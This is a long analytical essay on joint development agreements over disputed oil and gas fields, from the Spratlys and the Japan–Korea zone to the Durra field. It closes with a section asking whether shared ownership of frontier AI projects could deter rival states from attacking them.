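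The order matters for joint development well beyond the Falklands. The convention requires states to try to agree on provisional arrangements, and a tribunal found that Guyana and Suriname had both breached that duty. But their dispute was over a maritime boundary between two undisputed coasts. If the panel agrees with the Hamburg tribunal, a state whose rival claims the coast itself may be unable to enforce the duty. Many of the most hostile maritime disputes are about islands, so states would face the least legal pressure to share resources in the disputes most likely to involve force.

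Kapogianni still hopes that talks about environmental risk could lead Britain and Argentina to share the oil, much as Australia and Timor-Leste agreed to share revenue in 2018. This seems optimistic because Australia gave up future revenue from an idle field, and nobody disputed who owned either coast. Britain would give away part of a field that companies are about to develop, just after winning in court, and the islanders would probably object. A new agreement looks more likely if sanctions make the project much harder to finance or supply.

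### The 2005 survey and the Philippine backlash

In 2005, the national oil companies of China, the Philippines and Vietnam agreed to conduct a joint seismic survey of about 140,000 square kilometres of seabed around the Spratly Islands. The area was 19 times the size of the zone between Malaysia and Thailand. The governments did not sign the agreement, and it did not provide for wells or production.

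The Joint Marine Seismic Undertaking looked like an ideal first step because a survey does not permanently alter the seabed and the parties did not have to decide how to divide anything. The work went smoothly at first, but the arrangement collapsed in 2008 because of strong public opposition in the Philippines.

Critics objected that the government had kept the text secret and that part of the survey area was close to the Philippine coast, in waters that neither China nor Vietnam claimed. If they were right about the location, the Philippines had put undisputed seabed into a shared project. Timor-Leste had the opposite problem in 2002, when the limits of the joint area left most of Greater Sunrise on Australia's side. In both cases, the area's boundaries mattered more than the terms for sharing it.

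In 2023, 15 years after the survey ended, the Philippine Supreme Court ruled that it had been unconstitutional because the constitution requires the state to keep full control and supervision over the exploration and use of natural resources. The ruling limits the agreements that future Philippine governments can sign.

A joint authority would be especially hard to fit within that rule, because each state could veto the other's decisions and neither would have full control. A Chinese company could instead work as a contractor under Philippine law, but China would then have to accept Philippine regulation of seabed that it claims, which it is unlikely to do. A without-prejudice clause would not help much, because the Philippine problem is about who controls the work as well as who keeps the title.

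President Rodrigo Duterte tried again in 2018, when the Philippines and China signed a memorandum of understanding on oil and gas. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that Duterte and Xi Jinping agreed on a split of 60 percent for the Philippines and 40 percent for China, in return for a tacit promise to reduce tension. The split matches a Philippine rule that often requires majority Filipino ownership in such projects. So the two leaders could agree on shares fairly easily, as Malaysia and Thailand had, but the memorandum led to no lasting progress.

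The promised calm between China and the Philippines did not last. In 2023 the Philippines found 135 Chinese vessels at Whitsun Reef, inside its exclusive economic zone. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, then vowed not to concede territory and moved away from the 60–40 arrangement. Since no oil or money had changed hands, neither government lost any income when relations worsened.

### Why the Philippines is talking again

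The Philippines imports more than 90 percent of its oil from the Middle East. When the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut supplies in 2026, Marcos declared a national energy emergency on 24 March. Four days later, Philippine and Chinese officials met in Quanzhou, in southern China, for the 11th round of their regular talks on the South China Sea. Joint energy development was the main subject.

A joint zone could not relieve that shortage, since even the quick deal between Malaysia and Vietnam took five years to produce oil. But a crisis can make a minister more willing to defend an unpopular agreement, and it gives the Philippines a reason to sign that does not depend on trusting China.

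The two governments also want different kinds of deal. RSIS explains that the Philippines wants to treat energy separately from its security disputes with China, while China links them. At the Quanzhou talks, China's negotiator asked for more "concrete steps" towards stable relations. China was objecting at the time to American missiles in the northern Philippines and to Japanese combat troops joining a military exercise there.

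In bargaining theory, linking issues can make a deal easier, because a state can give up something it cares little about for something it values more. If China values weaker ties between Manila and Washington more than the oil, it could offer generous terms on the oil in return. But the Philippines relies on the United States for protection against China. If it gave up some of that protection for a share of oil revenue, it would be weaker when China next wanted to change the terms. Equal shares or a careful legal clause cannot solve this commitment problem.

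The Chinese side has also made cooperation conditional on what Manila says publicly. Yinan Bao, a researcher at a Chinese maritime institute, warned in ICAS's *Potential China-Philippine Joint Development of Oil and Gas Resources* that cooperation would become impossible if the Philippines used the tenth anniversary of the 2016 arbitral ruling for a new publicity campaign. Few Philippine presidents could promise not to publicize a ruling in their country's favor. In April 2026, RSIS judged joint development unlikely in the near term, and clashes at Scarborough Shoal, another disputed feature, had continued.

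Uncertainty about how much oil there is makes bargaining harder still. China has estimated that the South China Sea contains 125 billion barrels, while the US Energy Information Administration estimated 11 billion. A government that believes the higher figure will hold out for better terms. Meierding suggests that neutral scientific expeditions could narrow the gap, since governments are reluctant to sign when they don't know what they are giving up. But a survey that finds a large field may make every claimant less willing to compromise, as Beckman and Bernard's warning implies. Neutral data would probably help most where it shows that there is little oil.

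Vietnam, the third partner in the survey, had its worst confrontation with China over oil in 2014, six years after the survey ended, when China moved a rig into waters near the Paracel Islands. A few months later, officials from the two countries discussed joint development. The confrontation seems to have made sharing more attractive to them, at least for a while.

### Three other pairs

Equatorial Guinea and Gabon have been rivals since the 1970s over islands and waters in Corisco Bay, at the end of their land border. In February 2003, Gabon's defence minister landed on one of the islands and repeated his country's claim. Equatorial Guinea protested, and the dispute seemed about to escalate. After United Nations mediation, the two governments signed a memorandum in July 2004 on developing oil and gas in the bay, and also promised to settle their boundary.

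Meierding found no incidents over petroleum after that, but also no joint development or improvement in relations. The dispute over the islands went to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in May 2025 that Equatorial Guinea holds title to them. The court did not draw a maritime boundary, so the two governments still have to negotiate one. Their dispute is now more like the one between Malaysia and Thailand, where both governments accept who owns the land but disagree about the sea.

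Guinea-Bissau and Senegal inherited their dispute from Portugal and France, which had agreed on a maritime boundary in 1960. In 1989 an arbitral tribunal upheld that line. Guinea-Bissau rejected the decision and went to the International Court of Justice. In 1993 the two countries negotiated a settlement that created a large triangular zone on both sides of the 1960 line, where they share fish as well as petroleum. They reached a second agreement in 1995 and began issuing exploration permits in 2006.

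The zone helped the two states end a legal dispute that a court ruling had not settled. Guinea-Bissau could accept a boundary close to the colonial line because it received a share of the resources on the other side. But both states had already pursued the dispute through legal means rather than force for more than a decade before they created the zone.

North and South Yemen fought along their border, mostly in the late 1970s, and each supported the other's dissidents. In November 1988 they agreed to exploit oil together in an onshore area between them. Meierding points out that they had committed to unification seven months earlier. They became one country in May 1990, so the agreement between two states lasted only 18 months. A count of incidents between states leaves out the civil war that northern and southern forces fought in 1994.

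### Would they have fought anyway?

In each of these cases there is another plausible reason for the calm.

| Pair | Trouble before the agreement | Another reason for calm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| China–Japan | Destroyers near the gas field, 2005 | High cost of a naval clash; Japan's alliance with the United States |
| Britain–Argentina | War over the islands, 1982 | British military strength; restored relations |
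| Equatorial Guinea–Gabon | A minister's landing on a disputed island, 2003 | UN mediation; a promise to settle the boundary |
| Guinea-Bissau–Senegal | A rejected arbitral award, 1989 | A settlement of the whole dispute |
| North and South Yemen | Border clashes, worst in the late 1970s | Unification |

It is also easy to credit an agreement signed after a crisis with a calm that would have returned without it. China and Japan, and Equatorial Guinea and Gabon, reached agreements within a few years of a confrontation. Confrontations are rare, so the years after one are likely to be quieter whatever the governments do. If the annual risk of a confrontation is 5 percent, three quiet years will follow 86 percent of the time.

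Britain and Argentina offer the most useful comparison, because the same two states have been rivals both with an agreement and without one. The declaration was in force for eleven and a half years, and Argentina used no force over oil. In the nearly 20 years since it ended, companies have found a large field, Sea Lion, and decided to develop it, which is a much stronger provocation than anything before 2007. Argentina has responded with protests, sanctions and a lawsuit. If the declaration had been what kept Argentina from using force, Argentina's response to Sea Lion should have been more dangerous.

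The bargaining model can explain the absence of an Argentine invasion without the declaration. Suppose Argentina would have a one in ten chance of winning a war and would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. Its expected gain from war would then be zero, so it would have no reason to attack even if Britain shared nothing. After the defeat of 1982, its expected losses would realistically be larger, which would make war even less attractive, so Britain did not need to offer oil to prevent an invasion.

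Britain did have a reason to want the oil companies protected from economic pressure. Argentina could not drive them out by force, but it could threaten their other business in the region and frighten their suppliers. The promise in the 1995 declaration not to frustrate development covered this kind of pressure. Argentina passed its sanctions law four years after withdrawing from the declaration, so the declaration may have restrained sanctions more than force. Even this is uncertain, since Menem's government wanted good relations and might have left the companies alone without any promise.

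Equatorial Guinea and Gabon offer better evidence that joint development can reduce the risk of force. Neither had a navy strong enough to make resistance hopeless, the two had not reconciled, and a minister had recently landed on a disputed island. After the agreement, they avoided incidents over petroleum and eventually took the dispute over the islands to court. The memorandum on oil was only one part of what UN mediators helped them accept, and it may have worked mainly by giving both governments something to announce while they backed away from the dispute. If so, it was still useful, but its effect depended on a mediator and a path to a settlement as much as on shared oil.

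The evidence that agreeing to share gas worsens disputes over the islands is weak. The 2010 collision involved a fishing boat, and there is no sign that China or Japan became more aggressive around the islands because it had agreed to share gas elsewhere. Confrontations at sea have much more clearly disrupted plans to share resources. The collision ended talks on the gas, and Marcos moved away from sharing oil after Chinese ships gathered at a reef. An agreement that covers one small area gives neither side much to lose when a confrontation occurs outside it.

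Sea Lion will provide a better test of whether joint development prevents conflict than any of these agreements has so far. Drilling could begin in late March 2027, in disputed waters, with no joint development agreement in force and an Argentine president facing an election that year. If Argentina still relies on courts and sanctions once the rig arrives, it will seem even less likely that sharing kept the peace under the 1995 declaration. If it sends ships to obstruct the rig, the declaration may have done more to prevent conflict than its empty Special Area suggests.

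## Zones with a third claimant: Japan–Korea and the northern Gulf

When two states share a disputed gas field, a third state that claims the same seabed gets nothing. Japan and South Korea left China out of the zone they created in the East China Sea in 1974. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait left Iran out in 2022, when they agreed to develop the Durra gas field in the northern Persian Gulf. Iraq filed a claim that overlaps the field in 2026. The Japan–Korea agreement is also weak because either partner may leave after 50 years, and changes in the law have made leaving much more attractive to Japan than to South Korea.

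### How Japan and South Korea share the seabed

The Japan–Korea zone is about 80 percent as large as South Korea, according to the news aggregator Head Topics. That makes it roughly eleven times the size of the zone between Malaysia and Thailand. The governments originally divided it into nine subzones. Under the 1974 *Agreement between Japan and the Republic of Korea Concerning Joint Development* ("The World and Japan" Database), each government names a company for every subzone, and the two companies share costs and output equally.

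If the companies and their governments cannot agree on an operator after about five months, the companies draw lots. The operator's home state supplies the law for the subzone, so the draw could decide which state's law applies. This is a small counterpart, in a real treaty, to Powell's idea that states could settle a dispute by lottery. Both governments could accept the risk because the zone had several subzones and neither side's claim depended on the result.

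The treaty also lets each government treat its company's half of the petroleum as if it came from its own continental shelf. Each taxes only its own company, and neither has to admit that any of the seabed belongs to the other.

However, the system needs two willing governments. If one company leaves a subzone, the other may continue alone at its own risk, but only with the approval of the government whose company left. A reluctant government can therefore stop the work by withholding approval and not naming a replacement.

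Japan would breach the treaty if it did not name a replacement, because the treaty requires a new company "as soon as possible". The treaty provides for binding arbitration. If the two sides cannot agree on the third arbitrator, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses one, but the treaty does not say what happens if a government refuses to appoint its own. Even an award against Japan might achieve little, because a company that expects to find no oil will do the minimum.

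The companies explored the zone in the 1980s. According to The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan at crossroads over future of continental shelf development project* (2025), they found no commercially viable wells, and the project stalled after Japan stopped naming companies. The treaty requires a joint commission of officials to meet at least once a year. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the commission held its fifth meeting in 1985 and its sixth in September 2024. The sixth produced no concrete measures.

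### Was Japan waiting for better terms?

One explanation for Japan's loss of interest is dry wells, and another is that the law changed in its favour. Asan Institute's *Continental shelf agreement emerges as a new variable in Korea-Japan relations*, an opinion article by the legal scholar Shim Sangmin, traces the legal change. In 1969 the International Court of Justice described the continental shelf as a natural extension of the land. South Korea relied on this ruling in 1970 to claim seabed as far as the Okinawa Trough, a deep trench close to Japan's southern islands. The 200-mile rule in the 1982 convention then made distance matter more than the shape of the seabed, and later judgments moved away from the idea of natural extension.

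Most of the zone is closer to Japan than to South Korea, so a boundary based on distance would give Japan far more than half. Some South Koreans suspect that Japan has been waiting for the agreement to end so that it can claim this larger share.

Suppose the petroleum is worth 100 whenever the two countries extract it. Sharing it now gives Japan 50, whereas waiting until 2028 gives Japan 90. The table shows what that 90 would have been worth to Japan in earlier years at different discount rates.

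| Year of decision | Years until 2028 | Value of waiting, 5% annual discount | Value of waiting, 2% annual discount | Value of sharing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 50 | 7 | 33 | 50 |
| 1995 | 33 | 17 | 46 | 50 |
| 2010 | 18 | 36 | 63 | 50 |
| 2025 | 3 | 77 | 85 | 50 |

On these assumptions, waiting was a poor strategy for Japan in the 1990s unless it was unusually patient, so the dry wells better explain why it lost interest then. By 2025, waiting looks much better than sharing, even for a fairly impatient government, so the exit date probably matters more now than when the project first stalled.

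The table also treats Japan's 90 as certain. Shim points out that any boundary would still need South Korea's consent, and South Korea has excluded boundary disputes from the convention's compulsory court procedures. If Japan discounts the future by 5 percent a year and would get nothing from a deadlock, waiting in 2025 is better than sharing only if Japan has at least a 65 percent chance of eventually winning the larger share. Japan's legal position has improved, but that condition is hard to meet when South Korea can refuse to sign.

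Japan's bargaining position has strengthened much as a rising state's does in a commitment problem, but through legal change instead of military strength. South Korea, whose position has weakened, could not have protected its old share by attacking Japan, because a war would not have restored the law as it stood in 1969 and both countries depend on the United States for their security.

### Leaving the agreement

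The Japan–Korea agreement remains in force for 50 years from 22 June 1978 and then continues until one side ends it with three years' written notice. Either government has been able to give that notice since 22 June 2025, but the agreement does not end automatically in 2028. Many reports give 2028 as the year it expires, and *주한 日대사 “7광구 대립 불원”, 한·일 지혜 모아야*, an editorial in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, gives the date as 22 June.

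Neither government appears to have given notice by mid-2026. Head Topics described Japan as still considering notice and South Korea as wanting an extension. If neither has given it, the agreement cannot end before mid-2029, and each month without notice delays the earliest possible end by a month.

So Japan has no deadline to meet. It can keep the option to leave and use the threat in other negotiations, as Shim expects. South Korea has the same legal right, but threatening to leave only helps a government that would do better outside the agreement.

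Japan also has reasons to stay. In 2026 its ambassador in Seoul, Koichi Mizushima, told journalists that the two countries should avoid confrontation over the zone as far as possible and look for a solution together. Relations were good at the time. Anews' *South Korea, Japan reaffirm denuclearisation goal, closer defence ties* (2026) describes a joint search-and-rescue exercise, talks on sharing military supplies and wider cooperation on energy. In February 2026 South Korea protested a Japanese event about the islets of Takeshima, or Dokdo, but cooperation continued.

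The zone probably did not cause this friendship, because it has never earned any money and its commission did not meet for 39 years. The renewed cooperation began in 2022 and has more to do with North Korea, US encouragement and a series of leaders who wanted it.

The long initial term protected the agreement when relations were bad. In 2019, after Japan restricted exports of semiconductor materials, South Korea moved to end a pact on sharing military intelligence, but neither government could have ended the joint zone that year. The treaty stays in force for the full 50 years, and even an argument that the zone held no usable oil would have required only consultation. Argentina and Thailand, by contrast, left their agreements when their politics changed.

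That protection weakened in June 2025. A government that gives notice in anger must still wait three years for the agreement to end, which leaves time for tempers to cool and perhaps for an election. But the treaty has no provision for withdrawing a notice, so the two governments would have to agree on how to reverse it.

South Korean hopes for the zone's petroleum may make it harder to end the zone calmly. Head Topics mentions an estimate that the petroleum could be worth 9,000 trillion won, roughly $6 trillion. The drilling results do not support a figure near that size, but a president who appeared to give up such wealth to Japan would lose political support. Segye Ilbo calls the zone a time bomb and predicts an explosive dispute if Japan tries to take it all.

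A South Korean parliamentary research report recommends preparing for every outcome, including exploration without Japan. Shim adds that if the agreement ended, South Korea could do some technical work that now needs Japanese approval. Judging by the Guyana–Suriname arbitration, surveys would probably be lawful, but drilling would not. Both states could then send survey ships to the same waters without a commission or an agreed operator. This would more likely lead to protests than to shooting, because their armed forces now work closely together.

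### China's position

China objected to the zone from the start. In 1974 its foreign ministry said the agreement infringed Chinese sovereignty, and in 1977 it formally protested that Japan and South Korea had divided the continental shelf without China's consent.

The without-prejudice clause protects only the "respective Parties", Japan and South Korea. The treaty's rules for a field that extends beyond the edge of the zone also apply only to companies that Japan or South Korea has licensed. If a reservoir ran from the zone into an area where a Chinese company was drilling, the treaty would provide no way to divide it.

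China has told the United Nations commission on the continental shelf that its shelf reaches the Okinawa Trough, according to Head Topics. South Korea makes the same geological argument. If Japan left the agreement to gain a boundary based on distance, it would face two neighbours that rely on natural prolongation, though China and South Korea would also have to settle their own overlap.

China already produces gas in nearby waters. On 31 July 2026, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *New Movement by China Concerning Unilateral Development of Natural Resources* (2026) that China had begun installing another structure. The structure is on the Chinese side of the equidistance line between the two countries, so it is not evidence that China has started drilling in the Japan–Korea zone. Japan protested and again asked China to resume talks, presumably those on carrying out the 2008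 consensus.

Head Topics reports that Japan is cautious about ending the agreement, partly because doing so could give China a pretext to change the situation at sea. China would have no better legal claim, but Japan and South Korea would lose their common rules for the area, and a dispute between them would make a joint response to China harder. China, though excluded from the agreement, may therefore be helping to keep it in force. The agreement's survival benefits Japan and South Korea but gives China no reason to hold back.

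### The Saudi–Kuwaiti zone

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait began sharing a neutral zone between them in 1922. They divided the land in the 1960s but continued to share its oil equally. In 2000 they drew a line through the adjoining seabed, again without dividing the petroleum. Because the partners own the petroleum jointly and have settled the boundary between them, the arrangement is closer to the Saudi deal with Bahrain than to the Japan–Korea zone, but the boundary with Iran is unsettled.

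Oil production in the zone shared by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped for several years, despite good relations and decades of shared revenue. Khafji, the main offshore field, stopped producing in October 2014, and Saudi officials cited environmental rules. Wafra, an onshore field, stopped in May 2015. Saudi Arabia had extended the American company Chevron's concession at Wafra without consulting Kuwait, which objected, and Chevron then had trouble getting Kuwaiti permits for workers and equipment. The two governments signed an agreement in December 2019, and production resumed in 2020.

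The two fields could produce about 500,000 barrels a day. At $50 a barrel, each year of the halt postponed sales worth about $9 billion. Each country lost half of that output, which was roughly 8 percent of Kuwait's total production but only 2.5 percent of Saudi Arabia's, so Kuwait had more reason to end the quarrel.

Neither state threatened force, and there is no sign that either considered it. They had a defence alliance, Saudi Arabia had sheltered Kuwait's government during the Iraqi occupation of 1990 and 1991, and both had plenty of oil elsewhere. The case shows that friendly partners can stop producing for five years without fighting, but it provides little evidence about whether hostile partners would do the same.

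### Durra and the claimants outside the deal

The Durra gas field, off the coast of the shared zone, holds an estimated 220 billion cubic metres of recoverable gas. In the 1960s Iran and Kuwait awarded overlapping concessions there to companies that are now part of BP and Shell. Iran and Kuwait have since held many rounds of boundary talks without success. When Saudi Arabia and Kuwait agreed in 2022 to develop the field together, Iran called the agreement illegal.

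The dispute sharpened in the summer of 2023. Kuwait's oil minister announced that his country would drill without waiting for a boundary with Iran, TRT World reported. Iran's oil minister replied that Iran would explore on its own if the others would not cooperate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait then declared that "they alone have full sovereign rights" over the field's wealth, while inviting Iran to negotiate a maritime boundary. A few weeks later the six Arab states of the Gulf Cooperation Council backed them, according to TRT World's *Durra gas field belongs to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, GCC reaffirms*.

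Saudi Arabia's half share gives it a direct interest in defending Kuwait's claim. Kuwait would have been much weaker facing Iran alone. By strengthening Kuwait's position, the agreement may discourage Iran from using force, much as an alliance would. It also makes compromise harder, because Kuwait can no longer offer Iran part of the field without Saudi consent.

Iraq joined the dispute in early 2026 by sending the United Nations a map of its maritime claims. The filing treats two shoals off Kuwait's Bubyan Island as Iraqi, which would shift the boundary to Kuwait's disadvantage and widen the Iraqi shelf further south. A map in The Maritime Executive's *Iraqi Maritime Claim Unites Gulf Countries in Opposition* shows the Iraqi claim extending over Durra. The Gulf states quickly rejected the claim, but none of their statements gave the shoals' location, so its basis is hard to check.

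The Maritime Executive suggests that a nationalist claim helped some Iraqi parties as they competed for position after an election. Petroleum may still have helped the claim persist. In Shafaq News' *Basra movement*, campaigners in southern Iraq warn that a Kuwaiti gas-processing plant near Al-Zour would create an "economic reality" around the field before anyone settles the boundaries. The plant would cost a reported $3.3 billion and handle about 632 million cubic feet of gas a day. The campaigners asked Baghdad to use diplomacy and law and to avoid uncalculated escalation.

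An excluded claimant would be expected to object. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia want to develop the field early because doing so earns money and makes their control look normal. Iran and Iraq have a reason to object loudly before production begins, since silence could later look like acceptance.

Iraq's objections also have a precedent in the dispute before its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, when it accused Kuwait of taking oil from the Rumaila field, which runs under their land border. Iraq's debts and wider ambitions probably mattered more, and the accusation may have been largely a pretext, but it was part of Iraq's case for war.

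### The northern Gulf during the 2026 war

Iran's war in 2026 cut Kuwait's oil output to 490,000 barrels a day, less than a fifth of its prewar level, according to Arab News' *Kuwait capable of restoring 80% of production within a month, KPC says* (2026). The head of Kuwait's national oil company expected to restore 80 percent of production in less than a month and the rest within three to four months. That timetable suggests that Kuwait had shut down most of its wells and that few had been wrecked.

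These are national figures, so it remains unclear whether anyone struck Khafji or Wafra. There was little to hit at Durra, because its owners were still choosing contractors. *KJO selects contractors for Dorra gas project offshore packages* (2026), in the Middle Eastern business magazine MEED, reported on 12 August that the joint company that runs Khafji had selected contractors for two offshore parts of the project.

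Nine days later, MEED's *Dorra gas contract awards show resolve of project owners* (2026) presented the spending as a deliberate show of strength during a conflict with Iran. Commercial motives could also explain it, since Kuwait needs gas and the project had been planned for years. The war did not lead the partners to pause the project or offer a share to Iran, which also claims the field. By October, MEED's *Kuwait faces offshore oil and gas challenges* (2026) was reporting significant concerns about the security of Gulf projects.

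An attack on the shared fields, if there was one, would not prove that the Durra agreement was the reason. Iran had many motives for putting pressure on Gulf oil producers during the war, and Kuwait's own fields faced the same danger. It is clearer that Iran had nothing to lose from damage to installations owned jointly by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

### Qatar and Iran: one reservoir, two owners

Qatar and Iran drill their shared reservoir separately. They agreed on a seabed boundary in 1969, before Qatar discovered the field in 1971, so each knows which part is its own. Qatar began producing about a decade before Iran and took far more gas in the early years. Under the drainage model, this gave Iran a grievance, but Iran responded by developing its own side, South Pars, and did not try to stop Qatar's drilling by force.

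An agreed boundary was therefore enough to keep the drainage race peaceful for decades, without unitization or shared revenue. It helped that the reservoir was too large for either state to empty quickly, and that Iran could find companies to drill its own wells, though sanctions often slowed their work.

The installations were still vulnerable to a war that was not about how Qatar and Iran divided the gas. In June 2025 Israel struck an Iranian plant that processes gas from South Pars. In March 2026 Israel attacked South Pars installations again, and Iran retaliated with missiles against Ras Laffan, the complex where Qatar liquefies gas from its side of the reservoir.

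If the plants had been jointly owned, Iran might have hesitated to fire at a complex that paid half its revenue to Tehran, and Israel might have hesitated to destroy property that was half Qatari. But a joint plant in Iran would also have exposed Qatar to losses in a war it had not joined. Shared ownership discourages attacks by the owners and by outsiders who want good relations with one of them, but not by an enemy who cares more about damaging the other owner than about those relations.

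### Exit dates and excluded claimants

A right to leave on a known date rewards the partner that expects to do better outside the agreement. Malaysia and Thailand avoided this problem because their arrangement continues past its 50-year term if they still have no boundary, and neither can end it alone. The drawback is that a government may be bound for generations to terms that have become unfair, as Timor-Leste would have been if it could not have left its 2006 treaty with Australia. A compromise would let either side ask for new shares at fixed intervals while the zone stays in force. Japan could then seek more than half without threatening to end cooperation.

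An excluded claimant may have reason to harass a project. Suppose that harassment would cost the outsider 5, in a field worth 100, and would have a one in five chance of forcing the owners to hand over a third of the field. The attempt would be worth 6.7 on average, a net gain of 1.7. If the outsider already received a share of just 2, and would lose it by interfering, it would do slightly better to leave the project alone.

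The owners may refuse even that, because giving one outsider a share can attract others. If Kuwait and Saudi Arabia gave Iran a share of Durra to end its objections, Iraq would have a stronger reason to press its own claim, however weak. They could reduce this risk by giving a share only to a claimant that accepts a final boundary, which is close to what they have asked Iran to negotiate. But Iran would then have to give up its claim to the rest of the field, and Iran and Kuwait have failed to agree on a final boundary since the 1960s.

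## How far the evidence carries over to frontier AI

Some people hope that shared ownership could also keep the peace over artificial intelligence. If rival states jointly owned the project that built the most advanced AI, none would attack it, because the attacker would destroy its own share. A frontier AI capability is what the most advanced systems of the day can do, together with the computing power, staff and model weights that produce it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

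Nobody seems to have published a comparison of joint development zones with joint AI projects, so critics have not yet tested it. Rival states have never shared a frontier AI project. The evidence from the zones can therefore suggest where the argument is weak, but it cannot show what would happen if they did.

### Who argues for a shared stake

The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closest to making this argument in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He proposes that one or more companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, and sell shares worldwide, including to governments the host country regards as rivals. A single country might own up to 20 percent. He thinks rivals who own shares would be less likely to race recklessly against the company or sabotage it.

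A share of the profits need not bring much control. In Bostrom's illustration, the company has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the company might restrict who could buy the other two classes. Suppose 80 percent of the shares have one vote and 10 percent are in each of the other classes. A rival government that owned a fifth of the company, all in one-vote shares, would get 20 percent of the profits but only about 0.2 percent of the votes.

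That government would have income without control, as Bahrain does under its agreement with Saudi Arabia. A government that fears what an AI system could do to it would also want a say in how others use the system, or a copy of its own.

*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short online post, recommends a single shared programme under multilateral oversight. It argues that states may realize only in hindsight that AI has become decisive, so a frightened state might strike early. A shared programme would remove the reason to strike, but the post does not explain how the partners would stop each other from running separate programmes.

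Other proposals for joint projects leave the main rival out. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It argues that adversaries would fear a surprise attack from such a project less, because it would be hard to persuade so many partners to join a secret plan. The partners would also have to tell each other when a major training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and some of that information could reassure outsiders.

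This is a reasonable argument for allied projects, but it has nothing to do with a shared stake, because China would own no part of the project and would lose nothing if someone destroyed it. Iran is in the same position at the Durra gas field.

### Would anyone attack an AI project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. As AI Safety Newsletter explains, a state that built superintelligence could threaten its rivals if it kept control of it, or endanger everyone if it didn't. Either prospect would give rivals a reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by cyberattack.

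Joint ownership could reduce a rival's fear that another state will control an AI system and use it as a weapon, but it does much less to reduce the fear that nobody will control the system. A partner that expected a disaster would gain nothing by protecting its share, which the disaster would make worthless. It would probably try to stop the work from inside, and if the other partners outvoted it, it might sabotage the project.

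Critics doubt that sabotage threats would keep the peace. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that states would have no obvious point at which to attack, and would rarely have reliable enough intelligence about a rival's progress to justify a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if states protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A state might also strike the wrong data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

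Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and work led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Burdette also co-wrote, with Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for the American research organization RAND. The newsletter Import AI summarized RAND's view as being that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

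Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons why a country might not attack a rival's AI programme. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and his co-authors think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

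Karl Mueller suggests in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that China might also prefer to let the Americans go first. If Chinese leaders expect to copy American advances and put them to better use, spying on the American projects would make more sense than attacking them, which would destroy what they hope to copy.

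If an attack was already unlikely, it would be hard to tell whether joint ownership had prevented one. Researchers have the same problem with Britain and Argentina, because their 1995 declaration may have contributed little to the calm between them over oil.

### How large would the stake have to be?

In the earlier example of a preventive attack, a prize yields 100 in every period, war costs each side 10, and state A's chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 10 percent. With ten more periods to come, A expects 540 from attacking now and at most 210 from peace.

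Now suppose A also owns a share of B's AI project, which an attack would destroy. The share prevents the attack only if it is worth more than the difference of 330, which is more than three periods of the entire prize. The table shows how this changes if A also gets access to the technology, so that its chance of winning falls less.

| A's later chance of winning | Most A can expect from peace | What A expects from attacking now | Share needed to prevent an attack |
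|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210 | 540 | More than 330 |
| 20% | 310 | 540 | More than 230 |
| 30% | 410 | 540 | More than 130 |
| 40% | 510 | 540 | More than 30 |
| 50% | 610 | 540 | None |

If access keeps the two sides evenly matched, A has no reason to attack whether or not it owns a share. If A gets only money, its share has to be enormous to prevent an attack, and A has to believe that B will keep paying once B is strong enough to stop. A stake is therefore likely to prevent an attack only if it comes with something that limits the shift in power.

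Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about having the United States put assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it used AI to threaten another country's survival. They think this is one of the more promising ways to make a commitment costly to break, but warn that the gains from dominance could exceed any sum at risk. If AI also caused very rapid economic growth, an amount that looks huge today might seem trivial later.

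B may not want to share the technology either. If B gives A equal access and just enough of the prize to prevent an attack, B keeps 560 of the 1,100 total. If B keeps its lead, it gets at least 890 if A does nothing and expects 540 if A attacks. On these numbers, B should share only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 94 percent. If war were more destructive, B would be more cautious, but A would also be less likely to attack.

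A war cost of 10 is far too low for two nuclear powers. If it were 1,000 for each side, A would expect to lose 450 by attacking and would leave B alone, even without a share. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would not change this. He doubts that AGI could reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear force or stop every missile, partly because nobody could test such a plan under real conditions and the defender could use decoys. If he is right, the feared shift in power is much smaller than in the example. But Mueller stresses that leaders might still attack if they believed otherwise.

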